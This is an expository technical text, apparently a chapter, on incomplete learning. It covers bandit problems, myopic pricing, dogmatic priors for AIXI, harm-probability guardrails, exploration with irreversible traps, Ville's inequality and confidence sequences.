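Even an agent that avoids self-delusion can stop gathering the evidence it needs to learn which theory is true. This is called incomplete learning. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) traces the term to the economist Michael Rothschild.

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. Suppose there are two arms, and the agent knows that the first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. That probability is 0.7 under the true theory and 0.3 under the rival theory, and the agent gives the true theory a prior weight of 0.55. The agent always takes the arm with the higher expected payoff for the current round.

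If w is the weight of the truth, the unknown arm has an expected payoff of 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.4w, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when w exceeds 0.5. At the start it is 0.52, so the agent tries the unknown arm. A success multiplies the odds of the truth by 7/3 and a failure multiplies them by 3/7, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. As soon as failures outnumber successes by one, the weight of the truth is

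(0.55 × 0.3) / (0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.7) ≈ 0.34.

The unknown arm's expected payoff is now about 0.44, so the agent switches to the known arm. Both theories predict the same payoffs for that arm, so playing it leaves the weight at 0.34, and the agent never goes back. It earns 0.5 per round forever, when it could have averaged 0.7.

The probability of this outcome follows from the gambler's-ruin argument. Let h be the probability that failures ever lead by one. Either the first trial fails, with probability 0.3, or it succeeds, with probability 0.7, and the failures must then gain a net lead of one twice over. So

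h = 0.3 + 0.7h²,

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. Since successes are more common than failures, the smaller solution applies, and the agent abandons the better arm with probability 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Most of these mistakes come early: in 70 per cent of them, the very first trial fails. In the remaining 57 per cent of runs the agent keeps using the unknown arm for ever, and the weight of the truth tends to 1.

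The agent's beliefs are still reasonable at every stage. Among many such agents, with the truth drawn afresh from the prior for each, about 69 per cent eventually stop. The unknown arm is the better one for 34 per cent of those that stop, which is the probability they give to its being better.

A more favourable prior makes the mistake less likely but still possible. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.9, the agent stops trying the unknown arm once failures outnumber successes by three, which happens with probability (3/7)³, or about 8 per cent. If the true theory starts with a weight below 0.5, the agent never tries the arm at all.

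### Agents that look ahead

The agent in this example is myopic, meaning that it considers only the current payoff and places no value on what it might learn from a trial. A far-sighted agent would accept a lower expected payoff now for information that could raise its later payoffs. But if it discounts the future, it too may stop experimenting before it learns the truth.

Suppose the agent multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.9 for each round it is delayed. To find when the agent stops, consider the plan of trying the unknown arm until failures outnumber successes by one, counting from now. If the arm is good, the plan lasts an expected 6.55 discounted rounds and gains 0.2 per round over the known arm, or about 1.31 in total. If the arm is bad, failures come sooner, so the plan lasts only about 1.95 discounted rounds and loses about 0.39 in total. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as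 the odds that the arm is good exceed 0.39/1.31, or about 0.30, which corresponds to a weight of 0.23.

After one net failure the weight is 0.34, so this agent continues where the myopic one stopped. After two it is 0.18, and the agent gives up for good. The same calculation for other discount factors gives:

| Discount factor | Weight of the truth below which the agent stops | Net failures that end the trials | Probability of abandoning the better arm |
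|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.50 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 3 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4 | 3% |

Greater patience reduces the risk but does not eliminate it for any discount factor below 1. The far-sighted agent has made no mistake by its own standards. Given the chance it assigns to the arm being good, it expects further trials to lose more reward than they would gain. An outsider who cares whether the agent learns the truth, for instance because someone else will rely on its beliefs, may want it to explore more than it would choose to.

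### What economists and statisticians proved

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller chooses from a finite set of prices, discounts future profits and follows the best possible policy over an unlimited horizon. According to Keskin and Zeevi, Rothschild showed that even this seller has a positive probability of failing to find the best price in the long run.

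A seller with only a few prices to choose from can give up on one of them entirely, as the bandit agent does. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed that learning can also fail when the seller can choose any price in a continuous range. The seller in that model discounts future profits and knows that one of two linear demand curves is correct. For some pairs of curves, even the seller's best policy leaves a positive probability of never learning which one it is.

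Easley and Kiefer studied the general problem of controlling a random process with unknown parameters. Their agent also discounts the future and may give up some reward now for information that could increase its reward later. They found that complete learning is optimal in some cases, and gave a class of examples in which incomplete learning is optimal.

*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) connected incomplete learning to discounting in bandit problems. In its model, the agent's beliefs about an arm change only when it uses that arm, and the best policy is to choose the arm with the highest Gittins index. An arm's Gittins index is the fixed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and continuing with the arm for as long as it liked. The index includes the value of the information the arm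 might provide. In the example above, with a discount factor of 0.9, the unknown arm's index equals 0.5 when the weight on the true theory is 0.23. An unlucky run of payoffs can push the best arm's index below that of another arm, and the agent may then never use the best arm again.

These results concern agents that plan ahead optimally. Myopic agents are more prone to this failure, which can also affect non-Bayesian agents. Keskin and Zeevi proved that an agent can get stuck if it estimates an unknown parameter by least squares and then acts as if the estimate were exactly right. With positive probability, its estimates converge to a value at which its actions reveal nothing more about the parameter, and this value can be wrong.

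### A price that reveals nothing

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, worked out how a myopic seller stops learning when prices can vary continuously. The seller offers a price to one customer at a time and sees whether each buys. One of two demand models is correct. In the main example, a customer offered price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under model 0 and 0.8 − 0.3p under model 1, for prices between 0.5 and 1.5.

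The best price is about 0.78 under model 0 and about 1.33 under model 1. At a price of exactly 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 under both models, so neither a sale nor a refusal gives any evidence about which model is correct. The myopic seller charges this price when the weight of model 1 is 2/3, so the weight stays at 2/3 forever.

A seller who starts with a different weight might seem unlikely to land on this exact value. But Harrison and colleagues proved that when both demand curves are linear and such a point exists, the seller's weight can approach it and never jump over it. Suppose the seller starts with a weight of 1/2 on model 1. If model 1 is correct, its weight would have to pass 2/3 to reach 1. It can't, so it always converges to 2/3. If model 0 is correct, the weight of model 1 converges either to 0 or to 2/3. Their formula gives the probability of getting stuck as

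(1/2 × 1/3) / (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The seller therefore never learns the truth if model 1 is correct, and fails to learn it in half of all runs if model 0 is correct.

Unlike the bandit agent, this seller doesn't stop experimenting at a particular moment. The price keeps moving towards 1, and the difference between the rival model's forecasts and the true model's shrinks as it does, because that difference is 0.6 times the price's distance from 1. The forecasts also converged for the coin whose bias shrank like 1/t, but here the seller's own pricing causes the convergence.

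A seller stuck at a price of 1 earns 0.5 per customer on average, about 8 per cent less than the best price would earn under model 0 and about 6 per cent less under model 1. Harrison and colleagues proved that whenever learning is incomplete and the uninformative price isn't the best one, the total expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers.

Harrison and colleagues also give an example in which the myopic seller always learns the truth. The two demand curves are S-shaped and cross at a price of 0.95. As the weight of model 1 rises past 0.54, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, so the seller never charges 0.95 or anything very close to it. They proved that if the two models' probabilities of a sale differ by more than a fixed amount δ at every price the seller charges, each customer provides at least 2δ² nats of expected evidence, and the expected weight of the false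 model shrinks exponentially. Their numerical experiments with other families of demand curves suggest that such jumps are uncommon.

### A prior that no experience can correct

In the bandit and pricing examples, the agent gets stuck because of its early observations or because two demand curves happen to cross. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a prior can also keep an agent stuck, whatever it observes on its chosen course. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment positive prior weight and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. AIXI therefore looks ahead, and realizability holds if the true environment is computable.

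Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, such as always taking the same action, and an ordinary mixture ξ of all computable environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. They then construct another environment ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" mixes ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is any small number.

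While the agent follows π, both components give the same probability to everything it observes, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 95 per cent for ε = 0.05. Deviating from π yields no reward if ν is true and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.048. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so, even if any other action would in fact bring the maximum reward for ever. A positive reward after a single deviation would refute ν, but the agent doesn't observe one because it doesn't deviate.

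AIXI can perform almost as well or as badly as any computable policy, depending on its prior. Leike and Hutter proved that for every such policy and every margin of error, there is a prior that brings AIXI's expected reward within that margin of the policy's in all environments.

The bad prior alone doesn't explain the agent's failure, because a learner that only predicts can recover from an equally bad start. When the task is to predict a computable sequence with no randomness, changing the universal computer that defines the prior changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter, who describe such choices of prior as unlucky or adversarial, found no comparable limit for an agent that acts, because the bias in its prior can also stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct it. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but generally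 not those of actions it doesn't take.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically under π but punishes any deviation from π for ever, and the prior gives the twin much more weight. If the twin of the true environment starts out favoured over it by 20 to 1, the odds are still 20 to 1 after a million steps of following π, and the true environment's posterior weight can never exceed 1/21. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can remove the problem.

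### Untried actions and the probability of harm

An agent can have plenty of data about what follows the actions it takes (on-path) and none about the actions it doesn't take (off-path). This matters for estimating harm. The harm probability is the probability that a theory gives to a specified bad event, given the history and a proposed action, and the agent has often never tried that action. If two theories differ only in what they imply about an untried action, their odds stay at the prior value, however much the agent learns about everything else.

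Suppose an agent runs a plant and has never opened a certain valve. Two theories agree about everything except the probability that opening it causes an accident, which is 0.9 under one theory and 0.001 under the other. A guardrail checks each action the agent proposes and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm, averaged over the two theories, is above 0.05.

Suppose the valve is dangerous, but the dangerous theory has a weight of only 0.02. The estimated harm probability is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.019, so the guardrail lets the agent open the valve. Years of routine operation would not change this estimate. The agent can learn of the danger by opening the valve, but doing so will probably cause an accident.

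Now suppose the valve is safe and the dangerous theory has a weight of 0.2. The estimate is about 0.18, so the guardrail rejects the action. A single uneventful opening would lower the estimate to about 0.023, well below the threshold. But the guardrail prevents the agent from making that observation, so the false alarm can last forever.

The odds between the theories can change even if the agent never tries the action, as long as the theories link that action to others. In the pricing example, sales at a price of 0.8 give information about demand at 1.3 because each model links demand at the two prices. Evidence about a similar valve could help in the same way, as long as the theories also imply different forecasts for that valve.

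The result of Bengio and colleagues for i.i.d. data doesn't resolve the difficulty, because it assumes that no two candidate theories give the same distribution over the data. In their example of an agent in a fully observed environment, a theory covers both the environment and the policy that collected the data. Bengio and colleagues note that such a theory predicts what follows an action only if it gives the action positive probability. If the policy never opens the valve, the two theories about the valve give the same distribution over the data, so they can't both be candidates. But the agent needs to know the harm probability, and the two theories give different values for it.

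Even repeated trials may not show which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues allow for cases where the data don't record whether harm occurred, so its probability has to come from some other specification of what is harmful. Two theories might then make identical forecasts of everything the agent can observe after opening the valve, but disagree about whether the result was harmful. Opening the valve any number of times would then leave the odds between them unchanged.

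## How much exploration restores convergence, and what does it cost?

An agent can avoid incomplete learning by continuing to take actions about which the rival theories disagree. The criterion for dependent data requires that the squared Hellinger distances between the theories' forecasts, for the actions the agent actually takes, add up to infinity, which can happen even if the agent explores rarely.

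In the bandit example, one arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the other gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 or 0.3. Suppose the agent also tries the unknown arm in round t with probability 1/t, whatever it believes. These probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent tries the arm infinitely often and its beliefs converge to the true reward probability. If the agent explores with probability 1/t² instead, it makes only about 1.6 extra trials on average, and it can still keep choosing the fixed arm forever when the unknown arm is better.

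An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t loses little payoff but learns slowly. After n rounds it has made about ln n + 0.58 extra trials on average, each providing 0.34 nats of evidence. If the unknown arm is better but the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 against that theory, it needs about 430,000 rounds to reach even odds. If the arm were worse, the same 13 or 14 trials would reduce the agent's total payoff by about 2.7.

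### Evidence in every direction

Counting trials is not enough to measure exploration when actions combine several settings. In a linear model, each action is a list of inputs x, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the agent has to learn the weights. The information matrix, Σ x xᵀ, adds up the evidence from all actions so far. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues measure the evidence about the combinations of weights that the agent knows best and least, respectively.

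Suppose a machine has two settings and the operator always moves them together, using the input (1, 1) n times. The matrix XᵀX, where each row of X is one input, then has eigenvalues 2n and 0. The operator learns the sum of the two weights but nothing about their difference. Adding k trials of (1, −1) raises the zero eigenvalue to 2k.

If the operator fixes all the inputs in advance, least-squares estimates converge to the true weights as long as the smallest eigenvalue grows without limit. Inputs that depend on earlier outcomes can require more. For these, Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, gave a sufficient condition for convergence, which is that the smallest eigenvalue grows without limit and faster than the logarithm of the largest. Christopeit and Massmann (2013), in *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning*, state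 that the result also requires the noise to have zero mean given the past and some bounded moment above the second. They also report that Lai and Wei gave an example in which marginally violating the eigenvalue condition makes the estimates converge to the wrong values or not at all.

Such a failure can happen when an experimenter fits a straight line and sets each new input to the average of the earlier inputs plus the average noise so far. When the noise has been positive on average, the next input is high, but the next noise term still has mean zero and so tends to be lower than the earlier ones. High inputs therefore go with relatively low noise, and the estimated slope converges to the true slope minus 1. The smallest eigenvalue grows without limit, but only in proportion to ln n, the same rate as the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

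To follow this design, the experimenter must know the noise exactly, and therefore the true line. A learner without that knowledge would have to build a guess at the line into its rule and happen to guess right. Rootzen and Sternby (1984), in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation*, proved that such coincidences are exceptional when the noise is independent and normal with constant variance and evidence grows without limit in every direction. The estimates then converge for almost every value of the true weights, however outcomes affect later inputs. This result removed restrictions in Sternby's earlier paper, *On Consistency for the Method of Least Squares Using Martingale Theory* (1977). But Rootzen and Sternby point out that, like Doob's theorem, it does not guarantee convergence for any particular system.

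Lai and Wei's eigenvalue condition is sufficient for least-squares estimates to converge to the true values, but Christopeit and Massmann found that it is not necessary. In their economic model, people forecast a quantity, their forecasts influence it, and they revise the forecasts by smaller and smaller steps. As the forecasts settle down, they provide less evidence about how much they influence the quantity. For some parameter values, the smallest eigenvalue grows only as fast as the logarithm of the largest, so the condition fails, but the estimates still converge.

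According to Rootzen and Sternby, if evidence in some direction stays bounded, the agent's actions must settle into a fixed linear relation with the recent inputs and outputs, much as the myopic seller's price settled at the one price that provided no information. An agent can prevent this by switching forever between two linear rules, using a nonlinear rule, or using a linear rule too complex to fit any such relation.

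### When the prior stops mattering

The analysis by Du and colleagues covers the whole posterior distribution instead of a single estimate. At each step, any rule at all may choose the inputs on the basis of the record so far. The outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise of known variance. Their Theorem 1 has two conditions:

- the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix grows without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the largest (both in probability);
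- the prior density is continuous and positive at the true weights.

The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimate, with covariance equal to the noise variance times the inverse of the information matrix. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, tends to zero. Since the estimate converges to the truth and the variance shrinks to zero in every direction, the posterior concentrates on the truth.

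The eigenvalue condition is there partly because of Lai and Wei's example and partly because, without it, a prior with infinite density at a wrong value of the weights might keep some of the posterior probability near that value. The normal density has a factor that grows with the largest eigenvalue and an exponential factor that may shrink only at a rate set by the smallest. If the largest eigenvalue grows too fast, the normal density at a wrong value can also go to infinity, even though the probability of the region around it goes to zero.

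Many efficient bandit rules do not meet this condition. In a bandit problem, the eigenvalues are the numbers of times the agent has tried each arm. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), which picks the arm with the highest plausible payoff, tries inferior arms only about ln n times in n rounds. Theorem 2, the bandit result described earlier, therefore requires only that the agent keep trying every arm and that the prior density be bounded. Du and colleagues extend it to payoffs that are not normally distributed, such as counts or successes and failures.

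An agent that tries an inferior arm only ln n times in n rounds has tried it about 14 times after a million rounds. If the payoffs have a variance of 1, the standard deviation of its posterior for that arm's mean payoff is then about 0.27. Halving that standard deviation takes four times as many trials, which requires 10²⁴ rounds.

### Intervals that miss too often

A posterior that concentrates on the truth can still give the wrong amount of uncertainty. A 95 per cent credible interval is a range to which the posterior gives a probability of 0.95. Du and colleagues show that even when the prior no longer matters, the proportion of long experiments in which such intervals contain the truth may not be close to 95 per cent for every possible truth.

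Their example uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent chooses each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. There are two arms and two large batches of trials, and the agent updates its choice probabilities only between batches. If the arms have different means, the first batch shows which is better. If the means are equal, the posterior probability that the first arm is better is random and can land almost anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the batch. An arm whose average is low by chance in the first batch gets fewer trials in the second, so its average is less likely to recover. The averages are then not normally distributed, even in the limit, and the usual confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

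In a simulation with 10,000 payoffs per batch, the intervals for the difference between the means had close to the right coverage, except when the difference was near zero. Near zero, they contained the true difference too often for some values and too rarely for others. Du and colleagues suggest that these errors balance out when averaged over a prior, but that helps little if one needs a reliable estimate for the one environment the agent is in.

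Their other simulations measured how fast the posterior approached the normal distribution:

- With UCB on two arms over 10,000 rounds, convergence was fastest when the means were equal and slower the further apart they were, since UCB then neglects the inferior arm.
- With three arms whose payoffs depended on an observed context, convergence was fastest when each arm was the best in some contexts, and slowest when two arms were identical.
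- In a control problem, it was fastest for a system that no policy could stabilise, because evidence grew fastest there.
- On records from a fashion website, treated as a bandit with 80 arms, convergence was still quite slow over 12 million recommendations.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

Simple exploration schedules can fail in real environments, which may change over time, depend on the distant past, or make the effects of an early mistake permanent. For example, if an arm gives useful evidence only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t makes only one informative trial in total, on average, however long it runs. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a similar example to explain why fixed schedules don't work in general.

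Thompson sampling adapts better. In its general form, the agent draws one theory at random according to the posterior weights, follows that theory's best policy for a while, and then draws again. In the earlier bandit example, the myopic agent stopped trying the unknown arm for good when the posterior weight of the true theory fell to 0.34. At that weight, an agent using Thompson sampling would still try the arm in about a third of rounds.

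Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that this method's value (expected discounted future reward) converges to that of the best policy if the true environment belongs to a known countable class (see Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). Cohen and colleagues explain informally that the weight on the true theory never tends to zero, so the agent draws that theory infinitely often and gathers unlimited evidence about the best policy. If a false theory predicts something even better, the agent eventually draws it, tests the prediction and finds that it is false.

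The agent may still not identify the true theory, because it has no reason to test a theory that is too pessimistic about an action that isn't worth taking under any theory. In the valve example, suppose opening the valve is too risky to be worthwhile under both theories. The agent then leaves the valve shut whichever theory it draws, so it behaves optimally from the first day but never learns how dangerous the valve is.

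The guarantee also doesn't cover past losses. It compares the agent's prospects with the best prospects from its present position, so an agent that has ruined itself counts as optimal if nothing could now improve its situation. To show that the total loss since the start grows more slowly than the number of steps, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### What exploration costs when mistakes are irreversible

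A trap is a situation that the agent can't get out of. If exploring can lead to a trap, the agent risks more than a few lost payoffs. For example, suppose an action causes a fatal accident with probability 0.01 under one theory and 0.001 under another, and the agent considers the theories equally likely at first. Each trial without an accident multiplies the odds of the safer theory by only 0.999/0.99, so the agent needs 509 such trials in a row to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the more dangerous theory is true, the probability of surviving that many trials is about 0.6 per cent.

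Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero with probability 1. They say Thompson sampling has the weak version of this property, which requires only the average gap over time to tend to zero. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their "No Heaven" assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment cannot approach 1, which would require nearly maximal rewards from then on.

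Their central lemma is that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan of fixed length infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out one of these plans only ten times in one of these situations. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the plan is completed there an eleventh time, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent never makes the eleventh attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments, and its value stays below 1 in both. But in the second environment it could have had a value of 1 by completing the plan once more. It misses this opportunity each time the situation recurs, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

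The main theorem follows. Suppose that a plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε whenever the agent carries it out in a certain situation. If that situation keeps recurring, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often unless it is destroyed first, and its probability of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.001, that is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000. Therefore, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which such opportunities no longer recur. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, with opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of time steps.

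They also ran a small experiment in a ten-by-ten grid containing rewards and traps, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Thompson sampling and two agents that explore to gain information kept exploring until they fell into traps. An agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better than all three.

### Which assumptions carry the argument?

The argument depends most on the requirement that the agent do well in *every* computable environment, including those in which a seemingly useless action leads to very high reward on the eleventh or the millionth attempt. An agent that considers fewer theories may be able to rule out such rewards. For instance, if every theory it considers gives an action the same effect each time, a moderate number of trials can determine that effect. But the first trials may be fatal, and the agent still has to make them if the action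 is best under some theory that it can't yet dismiss.

Dropping the "No Heaven" assumption would help less than expected, because, as Cohen and colleagues note, all the asymptotically optimal agents they know of try everything even if nearly perfect rewards are available.

"Incapacitated" is a broader term than it sounds, because an accident counts as accessible only if its probability stays above some fixed ε each time the opportunity arises. If engineers improved a valve so that the risk halved with every opening, an accident would become inaccessible, though no opening would be completely safe. The agent could then keep opening the valve forever with a good chance of surviving. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but argue that the word fits an advanced agent in the real world. The theorem also sets no time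 limit, so it doesn't give the risk for a machine run for ten years.

The remaining option is to give up asymptotic optimality, which AIXI lacks. Like the far-sighted agents in the bandit example, AIXI may stop exploring when it expects further trials to lose more than they would gain. It may therefore miss large rewards, but Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of caution reasonable where traps exist.

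### Learning about an action without taking it

An agent can sometimes get the evidence it needs with less risk, for instance by taking safer actions that its theories link to the dangerous one. In the machine example, suppose the operator has used the inputs (1, 1) a hundred times and (1, −1) ten times, with noise of variance 1. The linear model then predicts the average outcome of the untried inputs (1, 0) with a standard error of about 0.17, which is about as precise as 36 direct trials. But this precision depends on the linear model. If the effect of the second setting is curved, the prediction can be wrong, and more trials of the same two combinations won't reveal the error.

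Cohen and colleagues list other approaches from research on safe exploration. An agent can practise in a simulator, as developers of self-driving cars do, or restrict itself to actions from which it can probably return. It can also watch someone else, but a careful human may never take a dangerous and unfamiliar series of actions, and may not recognise it as dangerous, in which case demonstrations would contain no evidence about it.

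Records of what happened elsewhere can replace the agent's own trials if the conditions were the same and the records are complete. A log of 509 safe openings of an identical valve gives the same odds of 100 to 1 as the agent's own trials would, at no risk to the agent. But if an accident destroys the log along with the plant, every surviving log contains only safe openings, whichever theory is true. Treating such a log as complete would make a dangerous valve look safe. To avoid this, the agent has to account for the chance that a log survives when it calculates the likelihood, or find out how many plants had such valves and what happened to those plants.

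## What is still guaranteed when the truth does not win?

An agent that explores too little may never become certain of the true theory, but exploring enough to become certain may destroy the agent. Two guarantees hold even if it never becomes certain. The true theory's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall below a certain lower bound, and the total error of the agent's predictions over all time is bounded. Both guarantees require realizability, but neither requires i.i.d. data or a particular policy.

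Both follow from the way a single observation changes the truth's weight. The learner's own forecast of the next observation z is the average of the theories' forecasts, weighted by their current posterior weights:

M(z | past) = Σ w(S | past) × P(z | past, S).

This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so observing z multiplies the weight of the true theory T by

P(z | past, T) / M(z | past).

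The truth gains weight if the observation was more probable under the truth than under the learner's forecast, and loses weight if it was less probable.

### The inverse of the truth's weight

Let W be 1 divided by the truth's current posterior weight. If the weight is 0.01, W is 100. The proof that W is a supermartingale has three steps:

1. Observing z multiplies W by M(z | past) / P(z | past, T), the inverse of the factor above.
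2. To find the average multiplier when T is true, we weight each possible observation by P(z | past, T). This cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of M(z | past) over the observations that are possible under the truth.
3. The learner's forecast probabilities add up to 1 over all observations, so this sum is at most 1.

The expected next value of W is therefore never above its present value (Lemma 4.1 of Bengio and colleagues). The calculation is the same as for the likelihood ratio of a single rival, but M already combines all the theories, so an infinite list of theories needs no separate argument. The theories don't need to be distinct.

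Suppose the truth is a coin with heads probability 0.7, the only rival is a fair coin, and the truth has a prior weight of 0.01. A head raises the truth's weight to about 0.0139, so W, its reciprocal, falls from 100 to about 71.7. A tail lowers the weight to about 0.0060, so W rises to 166. The average of W after the flip is 0.7 × 71.7 + 0.3 × 166, which is 100, the same as before the flip.

The truth's weight itself averages about 0.0116, up from 0.01. The learner doesn't expect this gain because it gives heads a probability of only 0.502, and with that probability the average weight stays at exactly 0.01. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes, the posterior weight of any theory is a martingale under the learner's own forecasts.

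The proof also holds when an agent chooses its actions, because the probabilities of those actions cancel in Bayes' rule. Even an agent that tried to lower the truth's weight could not raise the expected value of W.

### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville's doctoral thesis of 1939 brought betting and martingales to the forefront of probability theory, according to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). It contains an inequality that limits how high a supermartingale is likely to climb. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀ > 0, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

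P(W ever reaches W₀/δ) ≤ δ.

In betting terms, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, can't go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reports that Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, where the target is the casino's entire capital.

*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) sketches a proof in which the gambler stops playing on first reaching the target of 20 dollars. The stopped fortune is still a supermartingale, so its average at any time is at most 1 dollar. If the probability of having reached 20 dollars by then were above 5 per cent, those cases alone would bring the average above 1 dollar. The probability of reaching the target by any given time is therefore at most 5 per cent, and letting that time go to infinity gives the same limit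 on the probability of ever reaching it.

For a single time, Markov's inequality guarantees that a nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Applied separately to a thousand times, it allows a 5 per cent chance of failure at each, and these chances could add up. Ville's inequality limits the chance of even one failure, across all times, to the same 5 per cent.

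### A floor under the truth's weight

With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. This is Proposition 4.2 of Bengio and colleagues, and it follows from applying Ville's inequality to the inverse of the posterior weight.

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The inverse of the truth's weight starts at 100, and the probability that it ever reaches 100/0.05 = 2,000 is at most 5 per cent. So with probability at least 95 per cent, the truth's weight never falls below 1/2,000, or 0.0005. For 99.5 per cent, the lower bound falls to 0.00005.

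Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If an investor buys at 100 and plans to sell at 2,000, the probability that the price reaches 2,000 can be at most 5 per cent. If it were higher, the plan would return more than 100 on average, so the investor could expect a profit.

They credit earlier work for the result, including *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The result also implies that the truth's weight tends to zero with probability zero. If the weight did tend to zero, it would eventually fall below the lower bound for every δ. The probability of falling below the bound for a given δ is at most δ, and δ can be as small as we like.

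The floor is not very conservative. In the coin example, the truth wins in the end, but its weight drops below 0.0005 along the way if the fair coin's likelihood ratio ever exceeds about 20.2. The ratio can only cross that level on a tail, which multiplies it by 5/3, so at the crossing it is between 20.2 and 33.7. Its average over all runs must still be 1, so the probability of crossing is between 1/33.7 and 1/20.2, or between 3 and 5 per cent. The 5 per cent bound is therefore close to the true probability, and is higher only because the ratio can overshoot the threshold. Remark B.2 gives a case in which the truth's weight stays just above the floor for ever.

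A floor of 0.0005 still lets false theories hold up to 99.95 per cent of the total weight. The floor is proportional to the prior weight, so a true theory with a prior weight of one in a million has a floor of one in 20 million for the same δ. The 95 per cent is the probability, before any data arrive, that a theory's weight will stay above its floor if the theory is true. It isn't the probability that a theory is true given that its weight has stayed above its floor.

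### Confidence sequences

The learner can use the floor to decide which theories to discard, even though it doesn't know which one is true. It drops any theory whose posterior weight has fallen to δ times its prior weight or below. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops the true theory.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use this rule to build confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a sequence of sets of theories, one for each time, and with probability at least 1 − δ all the sets contain the truth. According to *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022), most if not all methods for building them rely on Ville's inequality.

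In the main example of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, an urn holds 1,000 balls, each green or red, and an observer draws them one by one without putting them back. The draws are not independent, because each one changes what is left in the urn. Each theory gives a possible number of green balls, from 0 to 1,000. Suppose the observer gives every theory the same prior weight, and the first ball is green. The probability of this was n/1,000 if the urn held n green balls, and 1/2 when averaged over all the theories. The ratio of prior to posterior weight for the theory with n green balls is therefore 500/n. With δ = 0.05, the observer discards every theory whose ratio is 20 or more, which rules out every n up to 25.

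In one simulation, 650 of the urn's 1,000 balls were green. After 61 draws, the 95 per cent sets for the numbers of green and red balls no longer overlapped, so the observer could conclude that most of the balls were green. It took 260 draws to rule out that at most 550 were green. After all 1,000 draws, the set for green balls contained only the true number.

The observer may check the set after every draw and stop for any reason, because the guarantee covers all times at once. The observer can also permanently discard a theory once it falls outside the set, even if its posterior weight later recovers.

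The lowest ratio of posterior to prior weight that a theory has reached so far also works as a p-value for that theory. If it has fallen to 1/50, either the theory is false or something with a probability of at most 2 per cent has happened. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) suggests that most statisticians who use p-values would probably accept one they can update in this way as data arrive. It also warns that Ville's inequality is only a mathematical result and cannot by itself justify a way of doing statistics.

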